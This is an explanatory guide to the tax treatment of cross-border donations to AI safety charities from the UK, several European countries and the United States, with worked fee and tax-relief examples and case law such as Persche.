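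**The Anglo-American Charity** is a UK charity that can send money to American nonprofits of the donor's choice. Open Charities' *The Anglo-American Charity Limited* describes its work as helping American taxpayers who also owe British tax, but people who pay tax only in Britain have used it too. In early 2025 it accepted gifts of at least £1,000 and charged 4% on gifts of up to £15,000, 3% up to £50,000 and 2% above that, with a minimum fee of £250. Some donors saw the same figures quoted in dollars, so donors may want to confirm the current terms before giving.

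One British donor used it in January 2025 to give £5,000 to Lightcone. The donor filled in the forms on a computer, emailed them back and paid by bank transfer. Gift Aid raised the gift to £6,250, and the 4% fee of £250 left £6,000. The charity later confirmed it had passed on $7,260. If the donor paid tax at 40% and claimed the further relief, the gift cost them £3,750, a price of £0.63 per pound left after the fee. For a basic-rate taxpayer the price would have been £0.83.

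At £5,000, the percentage fee equals the minimum fee. The smaller the gift below that, the larger the share taken up by the minimum fee. On a £1,000 gift, the charity claims £250 of Gift Aid and deducts a £250 fee, so Lightcone receives £1,000. A basic-rate taxpayer would do just as well sending the money directly, apart from bank charges. A higher-rate taxpayer still benefits from using the charity because they can personally claim back £250, so each pound Lightcone receives costs them £0.75.

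The Charities Aid Foundation (CAF), a large British charity that runs giving accounts, offers a Donor Advised Gift service for one-off gifts, which can go to organisations abroad. The minimum gift is £10,000 in cash or £25,000 in other assets. In early 2025, a donor who had compared the options put the fee at 4%, with a £400 minimum that would not raise the fee on any eligible cash gift.

| Gift | With Gift Aid | Received via Giving What We Can | Received via Anglo-American Charity | Received via CAF Donor Advised Gift |
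|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | £1,250 | £1,250 | £1,000 | Below the minimum |
| £5,000 | £6,250 | £6,250 | £6,000 | Below the minimum |
| £10,000 | £12,500 | £12,500 | £12,000 | £12,000 |

The table uses the early 2025 fees and leaves out card charges and currency costs.

For smaller or regular gifts, CAF also offers a Charity Account. The donor pays in, CAF adds Gift Aid, and the donor later asks CAF to send money to charities in Britain or abroad. This could suit someone who gives £100 a month, but the fee and the minimum overseas payment are worth checking first, because donors cannot take their money back. British DAFs from other sponsors may require too large a deposit. NPT UK, for example, requires £250,000 to open one.

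### Why donors can't pool their gifts

The £250 minimum fee gives small donors a reason to combine their gifts. If five people each send £1,000 to Lightcone through the Anglo-American Charity, they pay five fees and Lightcone receives £5,000. If one person collected the money and sent £5,000, they would pay one fee and Lightcone would receive £6,000.

Some of Lightcone's British supporters considered claiming Gift Aid on other people's money, but the rules allow donors to claim only on their own. HMRC gives the example of an office worker who collects £400 from colleagues and donates it from a personal online giving account. None of the £400 qualifies. A marathon runner who receives £100 from their mother and passes it on to charity can't claim Gift Aid on it either, although the mother could have if she had given it herself.

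Without this rule, any group of friends could get tax relief at the rate of its best-paid member. If the collector in the Lightcone example paid tax at 40% and the other four at 20%, the collector could claim back £1,250, of which £1,000 would be relief on the others' gifts.

A charity can accept a joint payment if each donor makes a declaration for their own share. Since April 2017, donors have also been able to authorise a platform to make declarations for them, as HMRC's *Annex ix* describes. But someone has to keep a record linking each pound to its donor, and the charity has to agree to the arrangement. One of the Lightcone donors asked about pooling and was told it wasn't possible.

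A single donor can lawfully get the same saving by waiting. Someone who plans to give £1,000 a year could keep the money in their own bank account and send £5,000 in the fifth year. Lightcone would then receive £6,000, instead of the £5,000 it would get from five yearly gifts. The donor needs to have paid at least £1,250 of tax in that fifth year, and Lightcone has to wait for the money. Other small donors swap donations with someone in another country.

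### What the charity has to check

These fees partly pay for paperwork. Under HMRC's *Annex ii*, a UK charity that sends money abroad must show that it took reasonable steps to make sure the recipient would use it for purposes that are charitable in English law. The recipient's charitable status in its own country isn't enough, so a UK charity must still show this when it gives to Lightcone, an American charity.

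If the charity fails to show this, it loses tax relief on an equal amount of its own income. In HMRC's general example, a charity with £31,000 of tax-exempt income makes a £7,000 loan that does not count as charitable, so it keeps its exemption on only £24,000.

In the April 2026 version of the guidance, how much checking HMRC expects depends mainly on the size of the payment and how well the charity knows the recipient:

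- For £500 to rebuild a church whose pastor the trustees know, a thank-you letter on headed paper is enough.
- For £10,000 of medicine for a foreign hospital, the trustees need records of why they chose the hospital and confirmation that the medicine arrived. The supplier's invoices aren't enough.
- For £250,000 towards a school building, HMRC expects a formal application, payment in stages, regular reviews and a right to recover the money if the project fails.

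A £6,000 grant to an established research group probably needs paperwork similar to the hospital's. If the charity has checked a recipient within the past year or so, it can usually rely on that check for another payment with the same purpose. This favours platforms that repeatedly send money to the same few organisations, and may partly explain why a service that will pay any American nonprofit needs a minimum fee.

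HMRC revised the guidance on 20 October 2026. According to the update notes in its *Detailed tax guidance for charities* (2013), the new version clarifies what HMRC expects on due diligence, record keeping and overseas payments. It also adds sections on paying individuals and on proportionality, the principle that the amount of checking should fit the risk.

**Payments to individuals.** A UK charity can fund an AI safety researcher directly if the work serves the charity's purposes. If the researcher lives abroad, the April guidance treats the payment like one to a foreign organisation. For a £10,000 research grant to someone in Berlin, a careful charity would probably want a written proposal, a signed agreement, a record of why it chose that person, and a report at the end. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, also expects trustees to check recipients.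 Withers' *Charity Commission issues new grant making guidance* notes that trustees may still let a recipient decide how to use a grant.

Donors can lose Gift Aid if their gift benefits someone close to them. In *Harvey v HMRC*, a 2024 tribunal case that HMRC summarises, a man's gift to a charity paid for a loan to someone connected to him. The tribunal held that the borrower had received a benefit equal to the whole loan, so the gift lost its Gift Aid. A donor whose partner runs a small AI safety project would risk a similar result by giving to a charity on the understanding that it would fund the project.

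### People who pay tax in both countries

American citizens who live in Britain usually have to file tax returns in both countries. A gift to an ordinary UK charity earns them Gift Aid but no American deduction, and a gift to an ordinary American charity does the reverse.

Donors taxed by both the United Kingdom and the United States often owe little American tax, because the United States gives them credit for the British tax they have paid. But Gift Aid relief lowers their British tax bill and therefore the credit, so without a matching American deduction, some of the saving can go to the IRS.

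Dual-qualified charities solve this problem by counting as domestic in both the United Kingdom and the United States. The CAF American Donor Fund, for example, is a UK charity that belongs entirely to an American one, CAF America. The donor gets receipts for both tax returns, and the fund claims Gift Aid. The fund has received more than £1.1 billion since 2000, according to its *Annual Report 2024/25* (2025).

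The Anglo-American Charity works in much the same way. The American (2014), a magazine for Americans in Britain, gave the example of a woman who wants her old university to receive $25,000. She writes a cheque for $20,600, and the charity claims $5,150 of Gift Aid, takes a $750 fee and sends $25,000. As a higher-rate taxpayer, she can claim back another $5,150, so the gift costs her $15,450 before any US tax saving.

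The best choice depends heavily on gift size. CAF American Donor Fund's *Charge schedule as from 1 October 2024* (2024) sets the fee for a one-off gift at 4.5% of the first £50,000, including Gift Aid, with a £400 minimum. The recipient of a £5,000 gift would get £5,850, or £5,800 if the fund had to verify a new foreign charity first. The Anglo-American Charity would deliver £6,000 from the same gift at its early 2025 rates. For smaller gifts, The American's *Charitable Giving (US and UK)* lists TrustBridge Global, whose dual-qualified partner accepts gifts from £750.

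The fund's DAF accounts are a poor choice for small donors, even though CAF advertises that they can open one with £5,000. The yearly charge is a percentage of the balance, with a £1,600 minimum that applies to balances below about £142,000. Gift Aid would raise a £5,000 gift to £6,250, but the charge would reduce it to £4,650 after a year, even if the donor made no grants. That is below the £5,000 minimum balance, and a donor who did not top it up could owe £3,200 for closing the account early.

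Dual-qualified funds are most valuable for gifts of shares. British capital gains relief covers only gifts to UK charities, so a UK resident who gives shares directly to an American charity can owe British tax on the gain even though they received no money. For shares worth £50,000 that cost £5,000, the tax could reach £10,800 at a 24% rate. An American at an AI company's London office might easily make this mistake by following advice written for colleagues in San Francisco. Giving the shares to a dual-qualified fund avoids the tax. CAF American Donor Fund charges an extra 1% for handling listed shares, or £500 on this gift (*Retention schedule as at 1 August 2026*, 2026).

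Very large gifts can also incur inheritance tax. Taylor Wessing's *Charitable giving for US and UK individuals* (2024) warns that a direct gift to an American charity could lead to an immediate 20% charge. The guide says the rule applies to people domiciled in the UK, but since April 2025 the test has mainly been how long the donor has lived there. The charge generally applies only once such gifts exceed £325,000 over seven years, so it mostly affects founders and early employees.

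## Giving from continental Europe

Donors in neighbouring European countries can get very different tax treatment for gifts to the same AI safety group. For example, a Dutch taxpayer can deduct a gift made directly to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligent AI. A German taxpayer has to use an intermediary, and the one MIRI lists handles only gifts of more than €20,000. A French taxpayer probably can't get any tax relief.

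In 2009 the European Union's highest court ruled that member states may not refuse tax relief on a donation merely because the charity is in another member state. The ruling gives donors limited help, because each country still applies its own definition of a charity and because it does little for American organisations.

### The Persche judgment

In 2003 Hein Persche, a German tax adviser, gave goods worth €18,180 to a retirement home in Portugal. Portugal recognised the home as a charity. The German tax office refused Persche's deduction because German law allowed deductions only for gifts to bodies established in Germany, and because he did not have a receipt on the German form. Germany's federal tax court, the Bundesfinanzhof, asked the European Court of Justice whether EU law permitted the refusal.

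In *Hein Persche v Finanzamt Lüdenscheid* (2009), the European Court of Justice held that Germany could not refuse a tax deduction for a gift solely because the charity was based in another member state. The court treated gifts, including gifts in kind such as towels, as movements of capital, which member states generally may not restrict. Five governments had defended the German rule on the grounds that tax offices can't supervise foreign charities. The court replied that a tax office can ask the donor for documents. It also rejected the argument that domestic charities deserve special treatment because they save the state money.

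But the judgment left tax authorities plenty of reasons to say no:

- Each country chooses which purposes it wants to support, so a foreign charity must meet the conditions of the donor's country as well as its own.
- The donor has to supply the evidence. If it is incomplete, the tax office can refuse the deduction, and it has no duty to ask the other country's authorities for help.
- The charity can decide that preparing and translating documents for a few foreign donors isn't worth the effort.
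- A country can generally refuse relief for a gift to a charity outside the EU if it can't get the information it needs from there.

The EU has no common law of charity. Under *Persche*, the treaties only stop a country from treating a charity worse because of where it is. PauseAI's global body, for example, has Dutch public-benefit (ANBI) status, but a German tax office could probably still refuse a deduction for gifts to it. In 2019 the Bundesfinanzhof, Germany's highest tax court, ruled against Attac, a campaign network, on the grounds that influencing politics and public opinion is not a charitable purpose in itself. Refusing the deduction on the same grounds would probably not breach *Persche*, because the tax office would treat a German group with the same programme the same way.

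Countries also vary in how readily they apply the judgment. MIRI's *Tax-Advantaged Donations* mentions donors in Denmark and France who got tax relief for gifts to charities elsewhere in the EU, and donors in Austria who still faced obstacles. These are informal reports from supporters, but they match what happened in Germany and France.

### Germany

German donors can deduct gifts worth up to 20% of their income under section 10b of the income tax act (*Einkommensteuergesetz*, EStG) and can carry any excess forward indefinitely. In 2026 the 42% tax rate starts at €69,879 of taxable income for a single person. For a donor well above that level, a €1,000 gift to a German charity costs €580 after tax, or €0.58 per euro given. Few people give enough to reach the 20% ceiling, though one donor, Rassmann, raised their giving to roughly 20% of income because of it.

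The simplest choice is a German organisation. COAI Research, a nonprofit company in Nuremberg, works on AI alignment, safety evaluation and governance, and issues German donation receipts. Its *Help keep humanity in charge of AI development* sets a goal of €210,000 for 2026, enough for two PhD positions at €90,000 each and €30,000 of running costs.

**Charities elsewhere in the EU.** Germany changed its law after *Persche*, but the requirements for donors are demanding. The finance ministry's instructions to tax offices (BMF, 2011) require a foreign charity to satisfy German charity law in both its charter and its conduct. *Steuerliche Anerkennung grenzüberschreitender Spendenzahlungen für deutsche Steuerzwecke*, from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2022), describes the difficulties. Suitable evidence includes the charity's charter,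 activity report, accounts and records of its reserves. It can also include board minutes, which a donor giving €200 a year is unlikely to request.

German law also requires a charity that works abroad to either support people who live in Germany or do work that could improve Germany's reputation. Tax offices normally presume that German charities meet this condition, but not that foreign ones do. Some legal scholars consider this unequal treatment a breach of EU law.

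The wording of a foreign charity's charter can also be a problem. In *Formelle Satzungsmäßigkeit einer ausländischen Satzung* (2022), the Bundesfinanzhof held that EU law does not oblige Germany to recognise charitable status granted under foreign law. It also objected to charters that rely on references to foreign rules, because a German official can't easily check what those rules mean.

Since 2024, foreign charities have been able to spare their donors most of this work by joining Germany's Charity Register. The federal tax office (BZSt) checks organisations from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway against German law, and those that pass can issue German receipts, according to its *Application for Entry in the Charity Register for foreign non-profit organizations*. The application is in German, and getting access to the online portal alone can take six weeks, according to the BZSt's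 *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Approval is not retroactive, so a donor who gives in November to a charity that joins in February should not count on a receipt.

American charities can't join the register, and a recent case suggests that direct gifts outside the European Economic Area will rarely qualify. The case concerned a large gift to a Swiss foundation. In *Spendenabzug für Spende an gemeinnützige Stiftung in der Schweiz* (2022), the Munich tax court (FG München) found that the German statute's wording excludes such recipients, and that the free movement of capital doesn't help if the other country has no duty to assist German tax officials. The Bundesfinanzhof upheld the refusal of the deduction in October 2025. The taxpayers' association BdSt reports in *Kein automatischer Steuerabzug für Spenden an Schweizer Stiftungen* (2026) that the donor had to prove that the foundation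 met German charity law, and that Swiss recognition was not enough.

Germans who want to support foreign AI safety groups can use Effektiv Spenden, a German charity that makes grants to organisations around the world. MIRI and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) both accept gifts through it, but only gifts of more than €20,000. MIRI offers the same route to Czech donors.

A donor with an income of €120,000 who gives €21,000 is below the 20% ceiling of €24,000 and can deduct the whole gift in one year. At a 42% tax rate, this saves €8,820, so the gift costs the donor €12,180. Someone who normally gives €4,200 a year could save for five years and make a single gift of this size, although MIRI would have to wait for the money. A donor with an income of €60,000 could deduct €12,000 in the first year and carry €9,000 forward.

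Smaller donors used to have an easier route. From 2014 the Effective Altruism Foundation, whose main project was CLR, forwarded gifts to charities worldwide without charging a fee. By late 2021 it had processed more than 28,000 donations worth over €19 million, an average of about €680, according to EAF (2020). German donors to CLR received their receipts from the foundation. Effektiv Spenden took over the German service at the end of 2020 and the Swiss one a year later. Effektiv Spenden still accepts smaller gifts for the charities and funds it features, including a fund for the long-term future, but donors to that fund don't choose the AI safety projects themselves.

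**The Maecenata Foundation**, a Berlin charity, may be a better choice for a German who wants to give €1,000 to a particular American group. It forwards gifts to charities worldwide after checking that each charity would count as charitable in Germany. According to the foundation's *International Donations*, a donor can nominate a charity that isn't yet on its list, and there is no minimum gift. The check usually takes about a month once the charity has sent its documents.

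Maecenata keeps 5% of gifts below €100,000. Giving through its online form costs another 1%, which donors can avoid by using a bank transfer. The donor's receipt covers the full amount. If a donor taxed at 42% gives €1,000 by bank transfer, the charity receives €950 before any bank charges and the donor pays €580 after tax, or €0.61 per euro the charity receives. Maecenata pays out small gifts once a quarter.

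The main obstacle is paperwork for the recipient, which must report how it spent the money and renew its registration every three years. A charity might reasonably refuse to do this for one €200 donor, so it is better for several German supporters to approach it together. Maecenata does not forward money to individuals.

PauseAI sends German donors to Stiftungen.org, the website of the Association of German Foundations, which is mainly a membership body. Maecenata looks like a more useful place to start, though it would still have to decide whether PauseAI's campaigning is charitable under German law.

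### The Netherlands

Dutch donors can give to AI safety groups more easily than donors elsewhere in continental Europe, because the Netherlands grants ANBI status to foreign charities that apply and qualify. Donors to a charity with this status don't have to prove anything about its purposes.

MIRI has ANBI status and asks donors to keep its Dutch reference number for their tax returns. PauseAI's global body has had the status since it was founded on 13 February 2024, according to its *Legal Information*. Giving What We Can also has it, so Dutch donors can make deductible gifts to CLR and Forethought through its platform. These organisations cover technical research, public campaigning and work on how society should prepare for advanced AI.

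PauseAI also expects to make small grants to volunteers who organise events or produce material. A Dutch donor to PauseAI can therefore help fund individuals and still get a deduction, as long as PauseAI chooses the recipients.

Dutch donors can deduct only the part of their ordinary gifts that exceeds 1% of income, and only up to 10% of income, so small gifts often aren't deductible. They can avoid both limits with a periodic gift, a written agreement to pay a charity the same amount every year for at least five years. Periodic gifts have their own ceiling, but it is far above what most people give.

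The Dutch donor from earlier has an income of €50,000 and gives €400 a year. The table compares three ways this donor could give €2,000 over five years, using the 2026 tax rate of 37.56% throughout.

| | Total deduction | Tax saved | Price of giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| €400 each year, no agreement | €0 | €0 | 1.00 |
| €2,000 in one year | €1,500 | €563 | 0.72 |
| €400 each year under a five-year agreement | €2,000 | €751 | 0.62 |

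Higher earners don't get more. The top Dutch tax rate in 2026 is 49.5%, but gifts save at most 37.56%.

A periodic gift commits the donor to one charity for five years, which is a long time in AI safety. PauseAI's Dutch foundation has existed for less than three. The agreement can let the donor stop paying if they lose their job or the charity loses its ANBI status, but not simply because they now prefer another group. A donor who wants more flexibility could ask whether Giving What We Can will sign a five-year agreement and let them change recipients. Otherwise, bunching gifts into one year loses some tax relief but leaves the donor freer to change recipients.

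### France

The 66% reduction gives French taxpayers one of the lowest prices of giving anywhere, at 0.34, but they have to pay the full amount first. Someone who gives €5,000 for the first time in 2026 declares it in spring 2027 and receives €3,300 that summer. The tax office pays an advance each January, but according to Service-Public it equals 60% of the previous year's reduction, so a first-time donor gets none. Because of the 20% ceiling, the donor also needs a taxable income of at least €25,000 to use the whole reduction that year.

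A French association can decide that it is of general interest and issue tax receipts without asking the government first. Tax officials check some associations and donors afterwards. The best-known French AI safety group is the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) in Paris. A donor should ask CeSIA, or any similar group, whether it issues a tax receipt (*reçu fiscal*) and whether it has a written ruling from the tax office (*rescrit fiscal*) to support it. A ruling isn't compulsory, but it makes a later challenge to the receipt less likely.

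**Other European charities.** A gift to a charity elsewhere in the European Economic Area can also earn the reduction. The government keeps a list of approved bodies, but The Connexion's *What is French 'approved list' for overseas tax-deductible donations?* counts only 31, including museums and medical charities. Approval is optional and lasts five years, according to *Le mécénat à l’international* (2026), a guide for companies by the French philanthropy association Admical. If a charity is not approved, the donor must be ready to show the tax office the documents the charity would have submitted for approval.

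Don Efficace tried to set up a French service for gifts to effective charities abroad. One source told it that the government refuses the first application for the list, then the appeal, and approves the application only after losing in court. Don Efficace proposes a different method in *Procedure to allow donations to European organizations to be tax-deductible in France*. A French association would collect evidence about a foreign charity and pay a law firm for a letter confirming that the charity should qualify. The association would then issue receipts and keep the letter in case of an audit.

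Don Efficace puts the cost at about €3,000 for the lawyers and €1,000 for translation. At a 66% reduction, the tax savings cover this once donors have given around €6,100 to that charity. A dozen supporters of a Dutch or German AI safety group could reach that in a year. But Don Efficace warns that a nonprofit may fail the French test if it spreads scientific knowledge produced outside France, which could exclude a group that mainly teaches courses on American research.

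**American charities.** France generally limits the tax reduction to gifts to organisations that are based and work in France or elsewhere in the European Economic Area. Admical describes two exceptions. One covers international bodies that France helps to govern, in practice the United Nations. The other covers French or European organisations that run their own programmes outside the area in a few fields, including humanitarian aid and science. These organisations must still follow the French rule against merely passing money on.

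During Lightcone Infrastructure's fundraiser in the winter of 2024–25, a French donor wanted to give about €5,000, which would have cost the donor €1,700 after a 66% tax reduction.

The donor first thought of Mieux Donner, a French organisation that promotes effective giving, but had confused it with Don Efficace's earlier attempt to set up a forwarding service. Guidance from the Centre français des fonds et fondations, which represents French foundations, suggested that an intermediary wouldn't help unless the work was humanitarian or connected to France. A fiscal sponsorship arrangement then seemed like it might solve the problem, and the donor cancelled a backup plan to swap donations with an American. But Effektiv Spenden, after consulting Mieux Donner, confirmed that the arrangement made no difference. The donor concluded that no indirect route would work unless Lightcone had operations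 in France, and went back to the swap.

That conclusion seems right for an ordinary gift to Lightcone. It may be slightly too broad if applied to all work in America, because a French charity could design its own AI safety research programme and pay American researchers to carry it out. But the donor could not then expect the charity to support whatever Lightcone wanted to do.

The case also casts doubt on MIRI's suggestion that gifts made to it through Effektiv Spenden should in theory earn tax relief in EU countries other than Germany. *Persche* may require France to treat Effektiv Spenden like a French charity, but a French charity could not pass the money to an American group. German law is less restrictive on this point, which is why Maecenata can send money to America.

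**A proposal to loosen the rule.** In September 2025 the deputy Christophe Naegelen introduced a bill to extend the tax reduction to organisations outside Europe whose work can't be done within the European Economic Area. *Proposition de loi visant à étendre le bénéfice de la réduction d’impôt* (Naegelen, 2025) gives the example of rare diseases that only laboratories outside Europe study. A tobacco tax would make up the lost revenue.

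The bill went to the National Assembly's finance committee. Admical's July 2026 guide still describes the old restrictions, so the bill had evidently not changed them by then. Even if the bill passed, Lightcone would struggle to qualify. A tax official could point out that people in Paris, Nuremberg and London already work on AI safety, so the work does not have to happen in America.

### Switzerland

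*Persche* does not help Swiss taxpayers, because Switzerland belongs to neither the EU nor the European Economic Area. Swiss federal law allows deductions only for gifts to tax-exempt organisations based in Switzerland. A donor's gifts for the year must total at least CHF 100, and the deduction cannot exceed 20% of net income. Cantons set the limits for their own income taxes, and most also use 20%. Because cantonal tax rates differ, the same gift can save a donor in Geneva far more tax than a donor in Zug.

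Effektiv Spenden has a Swiss association that can issue Swiss receipts. MIRI accepts gifts above CHF 20,000 through the association. CLR offers Swiss donors the same route but states its minimum as €20,000.

Because of the 20% ceiling, only people with a net income above CHF 100,000 can meet this minimum and get full relief. A donor with a net income of CHF 80,000 can deduct at most CHF 16,000 in a year. If they save up and give MIRI CHF 21,000, they get no federal deduction for the other CHF 5,000, because Swiss federal law, unlike German law, doesn't let them carry it forward. Someone with a lower income could instead give to one of Effektiv Spenden's own funds, or to a Swiss university or charity that does related work.

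### Giving Europe

Many European donors can use Giving Europe, called Transnational Giving Europe until 2026, to avoid having to prove that a foreign charity qualifies. It is a network of foundations, one in each participating country. The donor gives to the foundation in their own country, which issues a domestic tax receipt and sends the money to a charity in another member country.

Fondation de France's *Giving Europe, a unique network promoting cross-border philanthropy across Europe* (2026) uses a gift from an Italian to the Paris Opera as an example. Fondation de France, the network's French member, first checks that the opera meets French rules. The Italian member then checks it against Italian rules. Once both have approved it, Italians can give through the Italian member and get an Italian receipt.

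Giving Europe lists 19 countries: the United Kingdom, Switzerland and 17 EU members, including France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium and the Netherlands. It lists no Nordic countries. The network has vetted more than 1,300 organisations. It handled €27.5 million in 2024 and over €35 million in 2025.

Transnational Giving Europe (2025) lists a fee of 5% on gifts of up to €100,000, with lower rates above that. Bank charges are extra. The two foundations and the network each take a third of the fee. For a French donor, a 5% fee raises the price of giving from 0.34 to 0.36.

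The network is particularly useful for gifts to Britain. The Connexion reports no other known way for a French taxpayer to get relief on a gift to a British organisation. A British AI safety charity that passed both checks could therefore receive French donations at a price of 0.36, while an American charity with the same programme could not.

But the second check can be strict. Fondation de France is legally responsible for the receipts it issues, and it stopped accepting gifts for the British arm of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor families. According to an email quoted in *Procedure to allow donations to European organizations to be tax-deductible in France*, one reason was that GiveDirectly gives money to individuals it selects itself. An AI safety charity that mostly gives stipends to researchers might meet the same objection.

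Some charities also find the paperwork too much trouble. Fondation de France says access is free for charities, although the Maecenata Foundation mentions a one-off €500 charge for a listing on the central donation platform. A small research group should probably check how many European donors it has before applying.

A donor in the EU can avoid the fee by giving directly to a charity in another member state and relying on *Persche*. *Inspiring colleagues in Luxembourg on effective giving*, a guide by a donor there, calls a direct gift from Luxembourg to Effektiv Spenden "untested but legally plausible". The guide recommends Giving Europe instead for charities on its platform. On a €5,000 gift at a 42% tax rate, the fee costs the charity €250, while a donor who gives directly risks losing €2,100 of tax relief. The fee is worth paying if the chance of refusal is more than about one in eight.

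### Five other countries

PauseAI publishes advice for donors in many countries on giving to its global body. The table combines its entries for five of these countries with the membership of Giving Europe.

| Country | Which recipients qualify, according to PauseAI | In Giving Europe? |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Organisations approved in Belgium | Yes |
| Spain | Nonprofits approved under Law 49/2002 | Yes |
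| Italy | Charities in the national register, RUNTS | Yes |
| Sweden | Approved Swedish charities | No |
| Norway | Approved Norwegian organisations | No |

PauseAI's list is practical advice for its own supporters and leaves out some of the law. For example, PauseAI tells donors in France that direct gifts are not deductible, although a French donor could try to prove that a Dutch foundation meets French rules. *Persche* also applies in Belgium, Spain, Italy and Sweden, and Norway has similar obligations as a member of the European Economic Area. These countries can insist that a foreign charity meet their conditions, but they can't reject it just for being foreign.

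For someone giving €300, PauseAI's version is still close to the truth. Few AI safety groups will apply for approval in a country where they have only a handful of supporters. Belgian, Spanish and Italian donors can at least ask a group to join Giving Europe. Swedish and Norwegian donors have no member foundation, so they must either find an approved charity at home that already funds AI safety work or give without tax relief.

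## Sending gifts abroad from the United States, Canada and Australia

Donors outside Europe have no equivalent of *Persche*. An American, Canadian or Australian who gives directly to an AI safety group abroad normally gets no tax relief, so they need a charity at home willing to make the grant. Americans have several, with fees on a $5,000 gift ranging from nothing to $1,250. Canadians have fewer options, and Australians may have none.

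Tax treaties create a narrow exception to the American rule by allowing deductions for gifts to some charities in Canada, Mexico and Israel, but the IRS generally requires the donor to have income from the charity's country. For Israeli charities, the deduction also can't exceed 25% of the donor's adjusted gross income from Israeli sources. An American who consults for a company in Toronto, for example, might be able to deduct a gift to a Toronto research charity.

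### When an American charity can pass money on

If Americans set up a charity to raise money for a research institute in Berlin, the charity's own rules mostly determine whether its donors get a deduction.

If the charter commits the charity to forwarding whatever it collects, the gifts are not deductible under the IRS's 1963 ruling.

The founders could instead copy the charity in the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 66-79* (1966). Its name suggested that it existed to help one foreign organisation, and it raised money for that organisation's research projects. The IRS still allowed the deduction because the board kept full control of the money, even after approving a grant. The board also approved each project before raising money for it, required applicants to say how they would use the money and to account for it afterwards, and refused gifts that donors required it to pass on to the foreign organisation.

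Organisations like this are often called "friends of" charities. The IRS acts against those that exist only on paper. EY (2018) describes one that lost its tax exemption after it raised money in the United States and paid it to a foreign organisation without controlling how the money was used. The charity had no documents showing what the foreign organisation did with it.

**PauseAI US** is a sister organisation, not a "friends of" charity, but the same test applies. If a donor states a non-binding preference for the Dutch foundation, PauseAI Global, PauseAI US can still spend the money on its own work, which it describes as building a grassroots movement and lobbying American lawmakers. The two organisations have separate leaders, so a donor who cares which one gets the money should ask PauseAI US how often it follows such preferences. If a donor insists that the gift go only to PauseAI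 Global, PauseAI US should turn it down.

This route involves less paperwork than a grant from a DAF. The IRS (2019) explained in a letter to a member of Congress that public charities are not subject to the rules on foreign grants that Congress wrote for private foundations in 1969. PauseAI US would have to meet the same conditions as a fiscal sponsor that makes grants to a separate project, but it wouldn't need a lawyer's opinion on PauseAI Global's status.

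### Intermediaries

Many foreign AI safety groups have no American sister organisation. Some could open a "friends fund" at Myriad USA, a charity that collects American gifts for nonprofits abroad. The group then requests grants of at least $5,000 from its fund, according to Fidelity Charitable's *Myriad USA, Focus*. In August 2025 Myriad charged 5% of the first $100,000.

CAF America, which also owns the dual-qualified fund for Americans in Britain, offers a service for single gifts. The donor gives to CAF America, claims the deduction and recommends a foreign charity. Its *Donor Advised Gift* (2025) lists a fee of 8% on the first $100,000, with an $80 minimum. The minimum rises to $400 if CAF America hasn't already approved the recipient, according to its *DAG Gift Form* (2024).

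The fee on a $5,000 gift is therefore $400 in either case, but the fee on a $1,000 gift could be $80 or $400. For a donor in the 24% bracket who gets full marginal relief, a $400 fee exceeds the tax saving on any gift below about $1,670. A donor in that bracket who takes the standard deduction saves at most $240 in tax on a $5,000 gift, so they would do better to send the money directly and forgo the deduction.

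Donors who already have a DAF can ask the sponsor to send a grant abroad. Some sponsors do this through CAF America, and some make foreign grants themselves. Fidelity Charitable, one of the largest sponsors, does both, but its own programme has a $10,000 minimum. Fidelity Charitable's *Compare ways to give internationally* estimates 2 to 10 business days for a grant to an American charity that works overseas. A grant through an intermediary takes three to four weeks if the intermediary has vetted the recipient recently, and 12 weeks or longer if it hasn't.

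"Friends of" charities are convenient for DAF donors because the sponsor can treat them like any other American charity. NPT, another large sponsor, promises in *Specialized Grantmaking Services* to make grants to them without extra fees, vetting or delay.

For a grant that goes directly to a foreign nonprofit, section 4966 normally requires either an equivalency determination or expenditure responsibility.

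### How an equivalency determination works

An equivalency determination lets a DAF sponsor treat a foreign organisation as a US public charity. Many American funders get these determinations from NGOsource, a programme of the technology nonprofit TechSoup.

1. The funder requests the determination. An American lawyer, a certified public accountant or an enrolled agent (a tax adviser licensed to deal with the IRS) has to write it. According to the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2017), this person can be one of the funder's own employees.
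2. The foreign organisation fills in a questionnaire and supplies its governing documents in English. NGOsource's *Equivalency Determination* (2023) accepts machine translations if they are comprehensible. Most organisations also have to enter their income for the last five financial years, though the accounts need not be audited. A new organisation gives figures for the years it has completed and estimates the rest.
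3. The adviser compares the organisation with an American public charity. It must have charitable purposes, no private owners and enough public support, and its assets must go to charity if it closes. It can do only a little lobbying and must stay out of election campaigns.
4. The adviser writes up the facts and the conclusion. The funder keeps a copy in case the IRS asks for it, and can't rely on the advice if it has reason to know that important facts are wrong or missing.

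PauseAI says its global body has a determination from NGOsource. The body has existed only since February 2024, so it presumably had to estimate several years of income. Its purpose also makes the lobbying test important. The 2026 plan on PauseAI's legal page includes protests, training for volunteer advocates and research on policy measures. An adviser evidently accepted this mix once, but might not again if lobbying became a larger part of the work.

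PauseAI's determination is of limited help to American donors. According to NGOsource's *About*, each determination covers a specific funder for a specific period. Another funder has to request its own, which is cheaper and simpler if the organisation is already on file. A donor with a DAF should give the sponsor the foundation's legal name, Stichting PauseAI, and ask whether the sponsor uses NGOsource and whether the determination is still current.

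**Renewal.** A determination generally lasts until the end of the organisation's financial year after the one its facts come from. That can be up to two years, but many determinations are shorter. If the financial year follows the calendar, a determination made in December 2026 on that year's facts expires in December 2027, while one made in January 2027 on facts from that month lasts until December 2028. A donor who is in no hurry could save a renewal fee by waiting until January.

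Organisations don't always update what they tell donors. NLnet, a Dutch foundation that supports electronic communication, advertises a "valid" NGOsource determination that expired on 31 December 2024.

### How expenditure responsibility works

Expenditure responsibility is about a particular grant, not the recipient's overall status. The Council on Foundations lists five steps, which come from the rules for private foundations:

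1. The funder investigates whether the project is charitable and whether the recipient can carry it out.
2. Both sides sign an agreement that states the purpose of the grant, forbids using the money for lobbying and requires the recipient to return anything it doesn't spend on that purpose.
3. The recipient keeps the money in a separate fund.
4. The recipient reports on what it spent and what it did.
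5. The funder describes the grant in its annual return to the IRS.

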